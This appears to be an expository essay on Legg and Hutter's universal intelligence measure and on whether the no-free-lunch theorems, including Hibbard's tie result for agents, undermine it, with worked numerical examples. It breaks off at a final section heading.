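# No-free-lunch theorems and simplicity weighting in universal intelligence

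## What does universal intelligence measure, and where does the goal go?

Universal intelligence is a mathematical measure of how well an agent performs across every environment that a computer could simulate, with simpler environments given more weight. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised it to apply to any system that acts, whether animal, human or machine. Unlike an IQ score, which places a person relative to a population, an agent's universal intelligence does not change when other agents improve.

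In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) began by looking for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common. Most describe an individual succeeding at some objective in surroundings it does not fully know in advance. Legg and Hutter condensed this into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The rest of their construction expresses this definition mathematically.

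### Actions, observations and rewards

In this framework, an agent is a rule that picks the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment is a rule that responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. This exchange repeats forever. Both rules may involve chance, in which case the agent gives each possible action a probability and the environment does the same for each pair of observation and reward. How the agent chooses its actions does not matter, so it can be a program or a person pressing keys.

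Universal intelligence uses a reward signal because an agent needs some way to learn its goal. Building the goal in would limit each agent to one goal, and explaining it in words would exclude agents without language, such as dogs and cats. With a reward signal, the agent always tries to collect as much reward as it can, but what earns reward depends on the environment, much as a trainer can teach a dog many tricks with the same treats.

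Legg and Hutter illustrate the loop with the Two Coins Game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will show. A correct guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is $1 or $0. With fair coins, one head shows half the time, and zero and two heads each show a quarter of the time, so the best agent always guesses 1 and has nothing to learn. If the coins are biased so that each lands heads with a probability above two-thirds, the best guess is 2. An agent that keeps count of past heads will discover this bias and can then win more often than an agent that always guesses 1.

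An agent's score in an environment is the sum of the rewards it can expect, but which of two agents scores higher can depend on how many rounds are counted. Suppose one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the first leads by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second leads by 936 to about 900. The standard remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate. Legg and Hutter reject it for this purpose because the rate is a free parameter and any fixed rate makes the agent neglect rewards beyond some horizon. They instead allow only environments whose total reward over an infinite run never exceeds 1. The value of an agent π in an environment μ, written V(π, μ), is then its expected total reward, which lies between 0 and 1.

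The Two Coins Game as it stands breaks this rule because it can keep paying out dollars forever. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) keeps other small environments within the bound by limiting the reward in round k to at most 2^-k. Applying the same limits to the Two Coins Game gives always guessing 1 a value of 1/2 and always guessing 0 a value of 1/4. This schedule favours early success, but other environments have other reward schedules, and the measure includes all of them.

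### Why the environments cannot all count the same

Performance in one game is weak evidence of general ability, so the measure covers every environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate, subject to the bound on reward. This includes games of chance, because only the odds have to be computable, not the outcomes. Legg and Hutter leave out incomputable environments, partly because no computer could run a test in them and partly because most would have hardly any structure for an agent to learn.

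The remaining set of environments is still infinite. A hundred environments could each have a weight of one hundredth, but equal weights across infinitely many would add up to infinity if they were above zero, and to zero otherwise. Some environments therefore have to count for more than others.

That argument does not settle which ones, since any set of weights with a finite sum would do, including one that put chess at the top. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, citing Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Someone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 in an intelligence test answers 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter want a measure that, on average, rewards agents for reasoning in this way. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective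 on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the breadth of environments in the definition but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

### Measuring simplicity in bits

Weighting by simplicity requires a way to measure it. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the object on a fixed reference machine. The reference machine is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and choosing one amounts to choosing a programming language. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A record of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a trillion, because very few strings of that length can be produced by a program much shorter than the string.

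Legg and Hutter apply the same idea to environments. They number all the computable environments and define the complexity of each as the K of its number, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that specifies how the environment behaves. Changing the reference machine shifts K by at most a constant, but that shift can still change how two agents compare. No general procedure can compute K, because a very short program might produce the object only after running for an enormous time, and nobody can always tell whether a running program will ever finish. For this reason, Legg and Hutter offer universal intelligence as a definition, which a practical test could only approximate.

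An environment of complexity K receives the weight 2^-K, so each extra bit halves its weight. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has 1,024 times the weight of one that takes 30. The weight can also be read as the probability of producing the environment's shortest program by tossing a fair coin for each bit.

If every string of bits were a valid program, the sum of these weights would be infinite. There would be two programs of length 1 with a weight of 1/2 each, four of length 2 with a weight of 1/4 each, and so on, so every length would contribute 1. Legg and Hutter therefore use a prefix machine, on which no valid program is the beginning of another. If 0 is a program, for example, no other program can start with 0. The set 0, 10, 110, 111 meets this condition, and its weights (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8) add up to 1.

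If no valid program is the beginning of another, Kraft's inequality guarantees that the programs' weights sum to at most 1. Suppose we toss a coin and record the results as bits until they spell out a valid program. The probability of getting a particular program of length L is 2^-L. No run of tosses can begin with two different programs, because the shorter would be the beginning of the longer. The outcomes are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities sum to at most 1. Different environments have different shortest programs, so the weights 2^-K, where K is the length of an environment's shortest program, also sum to at most 1 over all environments.

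### The formula and the agent that maximises it

The universal intelligence of an agent π, written with the Greek capital upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^-K(μ) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all computable environments μ that respect the bound on reward. For each environment one takes the agent's expected total reward, multiplies it by the environment's weight, and adds the result to the rest. Because each value lies between 0 and 1 and the weights sum to at most 1, Υ also lies between 0 and 1. If the shortest program for the Two Coins Game were 100 bits long (a figure chosen only for illustration), always guessing 1 would add 2^-100 × 1/2 to an agent's score.

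An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not on how hard it is to do well there. Legg and Hutter describe an extremely intricate environment that gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. Every agent is optimal in it, but its weight is tiny because its program must specify all the intricacy, including the parts that don't affect reward.

The agent with the highest Υ is AIXI, which Hutter defined before the measure existed. He and Legg derived Υ from a ranking of agents that Hutter had built around AIXI. Legg constructs AIXI in steps, starting with an agent that knows which environment it is in. This agent can go through every possible future, weight each by its probability, and take the action with the highest expected reward, assuming it will choose equally well later. AIXI doesn't know its environment, so it does the same calculation on a mixture of all computable environments,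 each with a starting weight of 2^-K. As the history grows, environments that gave a low probability to what happened lose their influence on the calculation.

An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in that same mixture, so AIXI scores highest by construction. Legg notes, however, that the original AIXI discounts future rewards, and that it maximises Υ exactly only without discounting and in environments with bounded reward. No computer can run AIXI, because its weights depend on K.

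### Where the goal sits

The informal definition mentions goals, but the formula has no symbol for one. The goal is part of the environment μ, because μ determines when rewards arrive.

In the Two Coins Game, the world and the goal are easy to separate. The coins form the world, the part of the environment that produces observations, and the goal is the rule that a correct guess wins. If wrong guesses are rewarded instead, the best agent switches from guessing 1 to guessing 0 or 2, either of which is wrong three times in four. In Legg and Hutter's framework, this is a new environment with its own program and its own K, although the coins fall as before.

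Legg and Hutter knew that they were merging the goal with the environment. They discuss this while answering a different objection, that a universe need not limit the total reward it gives out. They reply that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the state of the universe, and that humans do this interpreting internally, as when they feel pain from touching something hot. But an agent in full control of its own rewards could give itself the maximum for ever, which would make the measure meaningless. They concede that "a more accurate framework" would contain an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that interprets the environment's state and rewards the agent accordingly. For their purposes, they judge it sufficient to "fold this goal mechanism into the environment". Legg's thesis repeats the passage almost word for word.

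This seems a fair answer to the objection about bounded reward, since one can impose the limit on a combined environment as easily as on a separate goal system. But the passage does not discuss how combining the world and the goal affects the weights. One program now specifies both, and the environment's weight depends on the length of the whole program. An extra bit in the reward rule therefore lowers the weight as much as an extra bit in the description of the coins. Suppose that, during the first thousand rounds, the game rewarded correct guesses only in rounds marked "yes" on a fixed, patternless list of yeses and noes. The program would have to contain the list, which would add about a thousand bits and reduce the environment's weight by a factor of roughly 2^1000, even though the world would be as simple as before.

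The first of two questions this definition raises is whether the average ranks agents at all. Legg and Hutter mention critics, including Bruce Edmonds, who held that universal intelligence is impossible because, by the no-free-lunch theorems, no algorithm beats another when all problems count equally. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorems do not apply because Υ does not weight environments uniformly. This reply succeeds only if the simplicity weighting separates good agents from bad ones, and a non-uniform weighting is not guaranteed to do that.

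The average gives little weight to complex goals. Legg points out that an agent able to predict only the sequences 0000… and 1111… would outscore Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, because those sequences have far shorter programs than chess. He calls this counterintuitive and traces it to the measure's strong emphasis on simple problems. An intricate goal in a simple world also needs a long program, so success at it adds very little to an agent's score. It is less clear whether this penalizes agents that can pursue such goals, and whether the separate goal system that Legg and Hutter set aside would remove any such penalty.

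## What do the no-free-lunch theorems prove?

The no-free-lunch theorems state that if every problem in a suitable set counts equally, all methods of solving those problems perform equally well on average. Bruce Edmonds's objection to universal intelligence relies on this result. Wolpert and Macready proved its best-known form, which concerns search, in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (1997).

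### Searching a black box

*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives the example of a chemist who wants the mixture of drugs that gives patients the best chance of recovery. The possible mixtures form a finite set X, and the possible results form a finite set Y. The problem is a function that gives each point in X a value in Y. A search algorithm can learn about the function only by testing points one at a time, and it picks each new point based on the points and values it has so far. There are |Y|^|X| possible functions, where |X| and |Y| are the sizes of the two sets, and Wolpert and Macready give each function the same weight.

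They also assume that an algorithm never tests the same point twice and that its score depends only on the values it has collected, not on computing time. The score could be, for example, the highest value after ten tests or the number of tests before the algorithm finds the maximum.

Under these conditions, for any sequence of m values, the number of functions on which an algorithm collects that sequence in m tests is the same for every algorithm. All algorithms therefore have the same average score, whatever the scoring rule.

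### Counting the functions

A small case shows why. If X contains three points, A, B and C, and the possible values are 0 and 1, there are eight functions. We write 011 for the function that is 0 at A and 1 at B and C. A fixed-order algorithm tests A and then B. An adaptive algorithm also starts at A, then tests B if the value at A is 0 and C if it is 1. The table lists the values each algorithm collects.

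| Function | Fixed order | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 001 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 010 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 011 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 100 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 101 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| 110 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 111 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The algorithms behave differently on the functions 101 and 110, but each algorithm gets each possible pair of values on exactly two of the eight functions. So both find a 1 within two tests on six of the eight.

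These totals would be the same for any other algorithm. An algorithm chooses its first point, P, before it has any information about the function, so P is the same for every function. If it finds a 0 at P, that result determines its second point, Q. It therefore collects a 0 and then a 1 on exactly those functions that are 0 at P and 1 at Q. The remaining point can have either value, so there are two such functions. In general, a sequence of m values fixes the function at m points and leaves the other |X| − m free, so |Y|^(|X| − m) functions produce that sequence. This count is the same for every algorithm because the choice of algorithm affects only which m points are fixed.

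Wolpert and Macready prove the general theorem by induction on m and extend it to algorithms that make random choices. The theorem depends on the ban on repeated tests. For example, an algorithm that tests A twice collects two 0s on four functions and two 1s on the other four, so it finds a 1 on only half of them. McDermott (2019) points out in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* that an algorithm can avoid repeats by storing its past results.

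### Why climbing is no better than descending

Hill-climbing searches for a function's maximum by moving from a point to a neighbouring point with a higher value. Everitt and colleagues note that when all functions count equally, even hill-descending, which moves to lower values, takes no longer on average to find the maximum.

Suppose five points lie in a row and each has a value from 0 to 9. A search has found a 4 at the second point and a 7 at the third. Hill-climbing follows the upward slope to the fourth point, while hill-descending goes back to the first. For every function that fits these results and has a 9 at the fourth point, another is identical except that the values at the first and fourth points are swapped. Both functions have the same weight, so a 9 is equally likely at either point. Across the full set, following the upward slope therefore hurts the search on as many functions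 as it helps.

If n of the |X| points have the desired value, an algorithm needs an average of (|X| + 1)/(n + 1) tests to find one, according to *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions* (Igel and Toussaint, 2004). With 99 points, only one of which has the desired value, the average is 50 tests.

### Exactly when the tie holds

All algorithms can also tie on some sets smaller than the set of all functions. In 2001, Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved that, for a finite set of equally weighted functions, all algorithms tie under every scoring rule if and only if the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed under permutation if shuffling any function's values among the points always produces a function in the set. For example, the set {100, 010, 001}, where each string lists a function's values at points A, B and C, is closed because moving the 1 to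 any point produces a function in the set. If we remove 001, the set is no longer closed, and the order of testing matters. Testing A and then B finds the 1 after 1.5 tests on average, while testing C, then A, then B takes 2.5 tests.

Closed sets of functions are rare. Igel and Toussaint's formula shows that 15 of the 255 non-empty sets are closed for three points and two values, and 511 of about 10^77 for eight points. They infer that a randomly chosen set is very unlikely to be closed. This tells us little about real problems, because nobody picks those by drawing a set at random, an objection McDermott repeats from earlier work by Whitley and Watson. Igel and Toussaint's better argument is based on the fact that in most practical problems some points are neighbours and others are not. If the highest value never lies next to the lowest in the problems of interest, the set of those problems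 cannot be closed, because some shuffle of the values would put those two side by side.

Igel and Toussaint then showed that all algorithms tie under every scoring rule if and only if the weighting is block uniform, meaning that all functions within a block have the same weight. Two functions are in the same block if each value appears the same number of times in both. The eight functions above form four blocks: 000 alone, the three functions with one 1, the three with two 1s, and 111 alone. Weights can differ by any amount between blocks.

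For example, suppose we choose the value at each point by tossing a biased coin that gives a 1 with probability 1/10. Then 000 has a weight of 0.729, each function with one 1 has 0.081, each with two 1s has 0.009, and 111 has 0.001. This weighting strongly favours 000, yet every algorithm collects two 0s with probability 0.81 and two 1s with probability 0.01. Wolpert and Macready had already pointed out that all algorithms still perform equally well under weightings of this kind.

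Legg and Hutter's reply to Edmonds, that universal intelligence does not weight environments uniformly, is therefore incomplete. The biased coin does not weight functions uniformly either, and it gives no algorithm an advantage. For one search algorithm to outperform another on average, the weights have to differ within a block, for example by giving 100 more weight than 010. A later section examines whether weighting by simplicity makes them differ in this way.

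The proof that block uniformity is sufficient uses complete searches, in which an algorithm tests every point in X. *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch* (Rowe, Vose and Wright, 2009) shows that, for a given algorithm, different functions produce different complete sequences of values and, when X is finite, every possible sequence comes from some function. A complete sequence lists its function's values in the order the algorithm tested them. Each algorithm therefore matches the functions in a block one to one with the possible orderings of their shared values. If those functions have equal weights, every ordering is equally likely under every algorithm.

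The condition is also necessary. Suppose that 100 has more weight than 010. An algorithm that tests A, B and C in that order collects 1, 0, 0 only on 100, while one that tests B, A and C collects it only on 010. If 1, 0, 0 scores one point and every other sequence scores nothing, the algorithm that starts at A has the higher weighted average score. The same construction works for any two functions in the same block that have different weights.

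That scoring rule may not be one anybody cares about. If the aim is just to find a 1 within two tests, every algorithm succeeds on the three functions with two 1s, because any two points include at least one of them. Giving those three functions very different weights would not break the tie on this score. Everitt and colleagues explain that a weighting that is not block uniform guarantees a difference under some scoring rule, but algorithms may still tie under a particular one. Where there is a difference, it may be small. Igel and Toussaint describe what remains as the possibility of a "Free Appetizer".

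### Predicting labels

Another version of the theorem concerns supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to label new ones. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a simple form of it. X is now a finite set of items, such as images of handwriting, and Y is the set of possible labels. The learner receives the correct labels for some items and guesses the rest, and its error is the proportion of those guesses that are wrong. If all functions from X to Y count equally, the expected error of every learner is

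(|Y| − 1)/|Y|

which is 1/2 with two labels and 9/10 with ten.

The proof takes one step. Suppose the learner knows that A and B both have the label 1. The functions 110 and 111 both fit this evidence and have equal weight, so either guess about C is wrong half the time. More examples would not help, since both labels would still be equally likely for each unseen item. To show how strange this weighting is, Lattimore and Hutter note that it would make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

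The result also covers methods for choosing between learners. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back some of the labelled data and picks the learner that predicts it best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares this with "anti-cross-validation", which picks the learner that predicts the held-back data worst. Under uniform weighting, both methods have the same expected error on new items.

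The restriction to new items matters because a learner can memorise the labels it has received. If A and B count as well as C in the three-item example, a learner that memorises the labels of A and B is wrong about one item in six on average, and a learner that ignores those labels can do worse. Wolpert observes that many published guarantees for learning algorithms concern the error over all items, so they do not conflict with the theorem.

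In the theorem, all mistakes also count equally. Suppose instead that missing a disease carries a penalty of 10 and a false alarm carries a penalty of 1. If both labels are equally likely, the average penalty per patient is 1/2 for always diagnosing the disease and 5 for never diagnosing it. Always diagnosing is therefore much better, even under uniform weighting.

Block uniformity guarantees that all search algorithms have the same average performance, but it does not guarantee this for learners. A search algorithm chooses which point to test next, and a block-uniform weighting makes all untested points alike. A learner has to guess labels, and some labels may be more common than others. With the biased coin, a learner that always guesses 0 is wrong a tenth of the time, while one that always guesses 1 is wrong nine times in ten.

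### From equal averages to the slogan

The theorems prove that all methods have the same average score under a stated weighting. People often summarise this too broadly, as the claim that no method is better than any other in general.

Two algorithms with equal average performance need not win equally often. In *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search* (1995), Wolpert and Macready wrote that if one algorithm beats another on some functions, then "loosely speaking" the other must beat it on exactly as many others. Taken literally, that is false. On the closed set {100, 010, 001}, compare testing the points in the order A, B, C with testing them in the order B, C, A. The first order finds the 1 two tests sooner on 100, but one test later on both 010 and 001. It wins once and loses twice, although both orders take two tests on average. Their 1997 paper discusses such head-to-head differences and gives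 an example in which one algorithm sometimes beats another by a margin that the other never matches.

The theorems also don't imply that real-world problems are equally likely. Wolpert presents the uniform weighting as a tool for proving results, not as a belief about the world. He and Macready describe an algorithm's average performance under any weighting as a sum over functions of each function's weight times the algorithm's performance on it. An algorithm does well when it performs best on the functions with the most weight. Universal intelligence has the same form, with environments in place of functions.

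The theorems also depend on the set of points being finite. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that they fail for functions of real numbers, except in a few extreme cases. Rowe and colleagues attribute such failures to the use of probability, and show that a version of the underlying symmetry still holds for infinite sets.

McDermott argues that the theorems do not imply the related slogan that an algorithm must be specialised to a narrow field to do well, because a general-purpose algorithm may already suit the problems people care about. For instance, if neighbouring points usually have similar values, hill-climbing can work well in drug design, engineering and many other fields. Wolpert and Macready add that the existence of structure does not by itself justify choosing a particular algorithm. If 100 has more weight than 010, it is better to test A before B, and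 if the weights are reversed, it is better to test B first. Someone who knows only that the two weights differ has no reason to prefer either order.

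## Do the theorems apply to agents that act over time?

The theorems on search and labelling concern methods that work on a fixed table of values. In Legg and Hutter's framework, by contrast, an agent's actions can change what happens next, the agent can return to an action that earned reward, and its score is the total reward it collects over time. Edmonds's objection assumes that the theorems also apply to such agents.

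### Edmonds's argument

Edmonds makes the argument in a chapter of *Parsing the Turing Test*, edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber (2009). Legg and Hutter cite the chapter as a 2006 work. The Turing test judges a machine by whether it can pass for a human in conversation. Some people object that this tests only human social intelligence, and Edmonds replies that there is no general intelligence to test instead.

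Edmonds begins with learning, which he concludes is an integral part of intelligence everywhere except in artificial puzzles. A universal Turing machine can run any program, but somebody has to supply the right one. The General Problem Solver, an early AI program that broke goals into subgoals, needed information that was both consistent and sufficient. In ordinary life, an agent usually has too little information or too much. It may have to run an experiment before it can decide, or notice that two of its beliefs conflict and give one up.

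He then cites the no-free-lunch theorem for search. An algorithm that beats random search must use some knowledge of its domain, and it will be efficient only where that knowledge holds. He concludes that no learning algorithm is both universal and effective and that, since intelligence requires learning, no intelligence is universal either.

Edmonds argues that an agent can't escape the theorems by having many algorithms and a controller that picks one for each problem, because searching for the right algorithm is usually no easier than the original task. He is correct under uniform weighting. Wolpert compared cross-validation with its opposite and showed that choosing learners by their past success gains nothing on average.

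Edmonds also concedes that the theorem is highly abstract, because people rarely face problems dominated by strange functions, such as those that are discontinuous everywhere. An algorithm may need to know only that a function is continuous. This concession weakens his argument considerably, because an algorithm that works only on continuous functions is limited to a domain so wide that many people would call the algorithm general.

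Edmonds and Gershenson (2012) restate the argument in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, writing that every algorithm has "blind spots" where another, possibly simpler, algorithm does better. They infer that intelligence is relative to an entity's goals and environment, and give the example that rats can be smarter than humans at navigating mazes.

Agents can differ in their average performance even if each does badly in some environments, just as a student can have the best average grade in a school without coming top in any subject. Universal intelligence is an average of this sort. AIXI has the highest score, even though it does badly in environments built to defeat it.

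AISafety.info's *what are the no free lunch theorems* reports that some people still use the theorems to dismiss worries about artificial general intelligence, arguing that fully general intelligence is impossible. It replies that the tie holds only over the set of all possible sequences. This is slightly too strong, since ties also occur on some smaller sets, including every set closed under permutation.

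### The reply and a rejoinder

Legg and Hutter reply to Edmonds that their weighting is not uniform, but they grant that someone might find a more general theorem that limits how high an agent can score on their measure. It could limit only computable agents, since AIXI faces no such limit. They knew of no theorem of this kind, but they write that if one existed and humans scored above the limit for feasible machines, humans would have to contain some incomputable element.

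*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues against the uniform weighting. The theorems assume that any observation is equally possible at any point, which the treatise calls absurd for real-world situations. It adds that general learning would then be futile, contrary to our experience. This is a good reason to reject the uniform weighting as a description of our world, but many other weightings would also allow learning.

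A result of Wolpert's challenges both replies. Suppose someone accepts that the right weighting is not uniform but has no idea which one it is, and so averages over every possible weighting of a finite set of functions. By symmetry, each function gets the same average weight. With two functions, for example, a weighting gives p to one and 1 − p to the other, and if all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely, each function gets 1/2 on average. A search algorithm that does better than average under some weightings must therefore do correspondingly worse under the rest, so defenders of a particular weighting need a reason for choosing it.

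The rejoinder does not transfer directly to Υ, because Υ covers infinitely many environments and cannot give them all the same average weight. But it applies to any finite set of environments, and agents can tie on such a set.

### A coin toss for every history

The simplest case in which agents tie needs no new theorem. The world can be any world, however orderly, and only the goal is random. A fair coin is tossed for every possible history of actions and observations, giving that history a reward of 1 for heads or 0 for tails, and the full list of rewards is the goal. The agent cannot see the list and learns only the rewards for the histories it goes through.

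Each step adds an action and an observation to the agent's history, so the agent never has the same history twice. Each new history has its own coin, and the earlier coins carry no information about it. Every agent therefore has an expected reward of 1/2 at each step, whatever it does, and an expected total reward of m/2 over m steps.

We can check this by counting. Suppose an agent has two actions, L and R, acts twice, and always sees the same observation. There are six possible histories: L, R, LL, LR, RL and RR. A goal assigns each history a reward of 0 or 1, so there are 2^6 = 64 goals, which we weight equally. One agent always chooses L. Another, the responsive agent, starts with L, then repeats L if the reward was 1 and otherwise switches to R.

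Both agents earn 1 at the first step on the 32 goals that reward L. At the second step, the agent that always chooses L earns 1 on the 32 goals that reward LL. The responsive agent earns 1 on the 16 goals that reward both L and LL, and on the 16 that reward LR but not L. That also makes 32, so both agents average a total reward of 1. Every agent receives each of the four possible pairs of rewards on exactly 16 goals, so no scoring rule based only on the rewards could rank one agent above another.

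The agents' scores do differ on particular goals. If only LR is rewarded, the responsive agent scores 1 and the other scores 0, and if only LL is rewarded, the scores are reversed.

The coin can also be biased. If it gives a 1 with probability p, every agent's expected reward is p at each step. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* mentions a similar result for search: all algorithms perform equally well on average if a function's values are independent draws from the same distribution.

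Being able to predict the world does not help an agent either if its rewards are random. In a version of the Two Coins Game where both coins always land heads, an agent soon learns to predict every observation. But if a new coin toss decides whether each guess is rewarded, this knowledge does not increase the agent's expected reward.

If the run never ends, this tie lies outside Υ, because an infinite list of coin tosses almost certainly has no program that produces it. A run of fixed length needs only a finite list, which a program can contain. If we halve the rewards to keep their total within the bound, and give no reward after the second step, Υ covers all 64 goals. Whether they produce a tie under Υ depends on their weights.

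### Hibbard's theorem

In 2008, a year after Legg and Hutter's reply, Bill Hibbard proved a tie for a much larger class of environments. His result differs from the limit they had imagined because it weights environments differently. The environments in his paper, *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008), are finite-state machines with n states. The current state and the agent's action determine the next state, an observation and a reward. The agent sees the observation and the reward, but not the state.

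Hibbard considers finite-state machines more realistic than Turing machines. He cites an estimate that the universe contains no more than 10^90 bits of information, which would make the universe a finite-state machine.

Hibbard's theorem, Proposition 2, covers machines that can never return to a state they have left. Such a machine eventually runs out of states, so he also requires that it last for all the steps that count towards the score. All machines with the same number of states have the same weight and the same schedule for weighting rewards over time. Under these conditions, every agent has the same measured intelligence, which is the unweighted average of the possible rewards. This is 1/2 if the possible rewards are 0 and 1, and 5/12 if they are 0, 1/4 and 1.

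The proof pairs machines that differ in a single reward. For a given state, action and two possible rewards, say 0 and 1, each machine that gives a reward of 0 for that action in that state is paired with one that gives 1 and is otherwise identical. Changing a reward does not change which states follow which, so if one machine in a pair never repeats a state, neither does the other.

An agent placed in either twin sees the same observations and rewards until it takes the chosen action in the chosen state, so at any given step it is equally likely to arrive there in both twins. Since it can be in that state only once, it cannot have met the altered reward earlier and learned from it. So for every machine that gives the agent a reward of 0 at this point, another with the same weight gives it 1. The same holds for every state, action and pair of rewards, so across all the machines each reward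 is equally likely at every step. The agent may act differently in the twins afterwards, but the same argument applies to each later reward, which has its own set of twins.

The weights in this theorem need not be uniform overall, because Hibbard lets the total weight of each size of machine take any value. If that total halved with each extra state, small machines would count for far more than large ones, but all agents would still tie. This is a kind of preference for simplicity, but it gives no agent an advantage because it weights all machines of the same size equally. Legg and Hutter's reply is therefore incomplete for agents, as it is for search, where block-uniform weightings have the same effect.

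Also, the proof changes only the rewards, so twins share a world, with the same states and observations, and differ only in their goal. Averaging over the ways of assigning rewards in a single world would give the same tie. Since the tie would hold in each world separately, it would also hold under any weighting of the worlds, including one that strongly favoured simple worlds. A proposal that weights goals and worlds separately would therefore still produce the tie if it weighted all goals equally.

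Hibbard describes his weighting as one in which an environment's past behaviour provides no information about its future behaviour. Agents would still tie if past behaviour revealed everything about future observations, as long as it revealed nothing about future rewards.

Hibbard also wondered whether Υ itself could produce a tie with the right choice of reference machine. He found an obstacle, which is that many of his finite-state machines behave identically, while Υ counts each behaviour only once. Giving the machines equal weight would therefore not give their behaviours equal weight.

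The 64 goals above avoid this problem because no two of them give the same rewards for every history. In one possible programming language, a 1 followed by six more bits specifies one of these goals, and every other program consists of 20 zeros followed by a program in some ordinary language. Each of the 64 environments has a K of 7 bits and a weight of 1/128, so together they have a weight of 1/2. All other environments together have a weight of at most 2^-20, or about one millionth. Every agent gets the same average on the 64, so no two agents' scores can differ by more than about a millionth.

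This example shows that even a true simplicity weighting can give agents almost equal scores if the language makes the wrong environments simple. The language is contrived to make that point, and Hibbard uses a similar construction to let any single environment dominate the measure.

### What changes when situations recur

Hibbard assumes that no state repeats, much as the search theorem assumes that no test repeats. If states can repeat, agents can differ in average performance even when all goals count equally.

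One example is a machine with a single state and two actions. Before the run, one coin toss for each action sets its reward permanently to 0 or 1, so there are four equally likely goals. The table shows the total reward over three steps for an agent that always takes the first action and one that starts with the first action but switches whenever it receives a 0.

| First action pays | Second action pays | Always first | Switch after a 0 |
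|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | | 1.5 | 2 |

The advantage grows with time. Over 100 steps, the switching agent averages 74.75 and the other agent averages 50. Over three steps, an agent that did the reverse, switching after a 1 and staying after a 0, would average 1. Reward-blind agents, whose actions do not depend on the rewards they have received, all average 1.5 over three steps, because each of their actions receives a reward of 1 on half the goals.

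The pairing argument fails here because the agent can receive the altered reward more than once. The switching agent's earlier rewards lead it towards the better action. At the third step, it takes the first action on both of the goals where that action gives a reward of 1, but on only one of the two where it gives 0.

Wolpert and Macready, who proved the original theorem, recognise this exception in *Coevolutionary Free Lunches*. They write that no-free-lunch results need not apply to multi-armed bandits, problems in which a player chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payoffs, because the player may return to a machine it has already tried. Their original theorem banned repeats to compare how well algorithms choose new points. An agent that receives a reward at every step also has to know when to stop trying new options.

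They describe another exception, in which a program trains by playing both sides of a game and then faces an opponent who finds the reply to its chosen move that is worst for the program. Some training methods do better than others averaged over all such games. For example, once a method finds a reply that makes one move worse than another, it can skip the remaining replies to the worse move. This exception arises because the final score can depend on payoffs that never came up in training. The exception does not apply to Υ, which adds up only the rewards the agent receives.

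One agent beats another even though the four goals in the table count equally, because those goals are a small and orderly selection. With two actions and three steps, there are 14 possible histories and 2^14 = 16,384 ways to assign each of them a reward of 0 or 1. Only four of these assignments make the reward depend on the latest action alone. Giving all the weight to those four amounts to assuming that the same action always gives the same reward, and the switching agent benefits from that assumption.

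Hibbard acknowledges that his ban on repeated states may seem artificial, but he argues that it holds in the physical universe, because the second law of thermodynamics implies that the universe as a whole never returns to exactly the same state. This does not make his equal weighting realistic. As he notes, people learn by recognising that a present situation resembles earlier ones. The universe is in a different state today than it was yesterday, but a hot stove still burns. Under equal weighting, being burned yesterday would give us no reason to expect a hot stove to burn us today.

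### Which premises survive

Edmonds's premise that intelligence requires learning survives, and Υ respects it, since agents that learn quickly collect more reward.

The premise that all methods have the same average performance fails for Υ. It holds when goals count equally and no situation recurs, but Υ includes environments in which situations recur, and it weights goals in the same world differently if they take programs of different lengths to specify. The agents' scores would be nearly equal only with a contrived reference machine.

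His claim that any advantage depends on knowledge of the domain also holds. An agent with a high Υ does well because it suits the environments with the most weight, and the preference for simple environments is an unusually broad assumption about what the agent will face. Lattimore and Hutter call this kind of bias universal because it does not favour any class of structured problems over another. Hibbard agrees in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* that some such assumption is unavoidable, because a useful measure has to weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

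The conclusion that universal intelligence is impossible is therefore right if "universal" means best in every environment, but it does not follow if "universal" means having the highest average performance across all environments, which is what Legg and Hutter set out to measure.

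## How does weighting by simplicity break the tie, and by how much?

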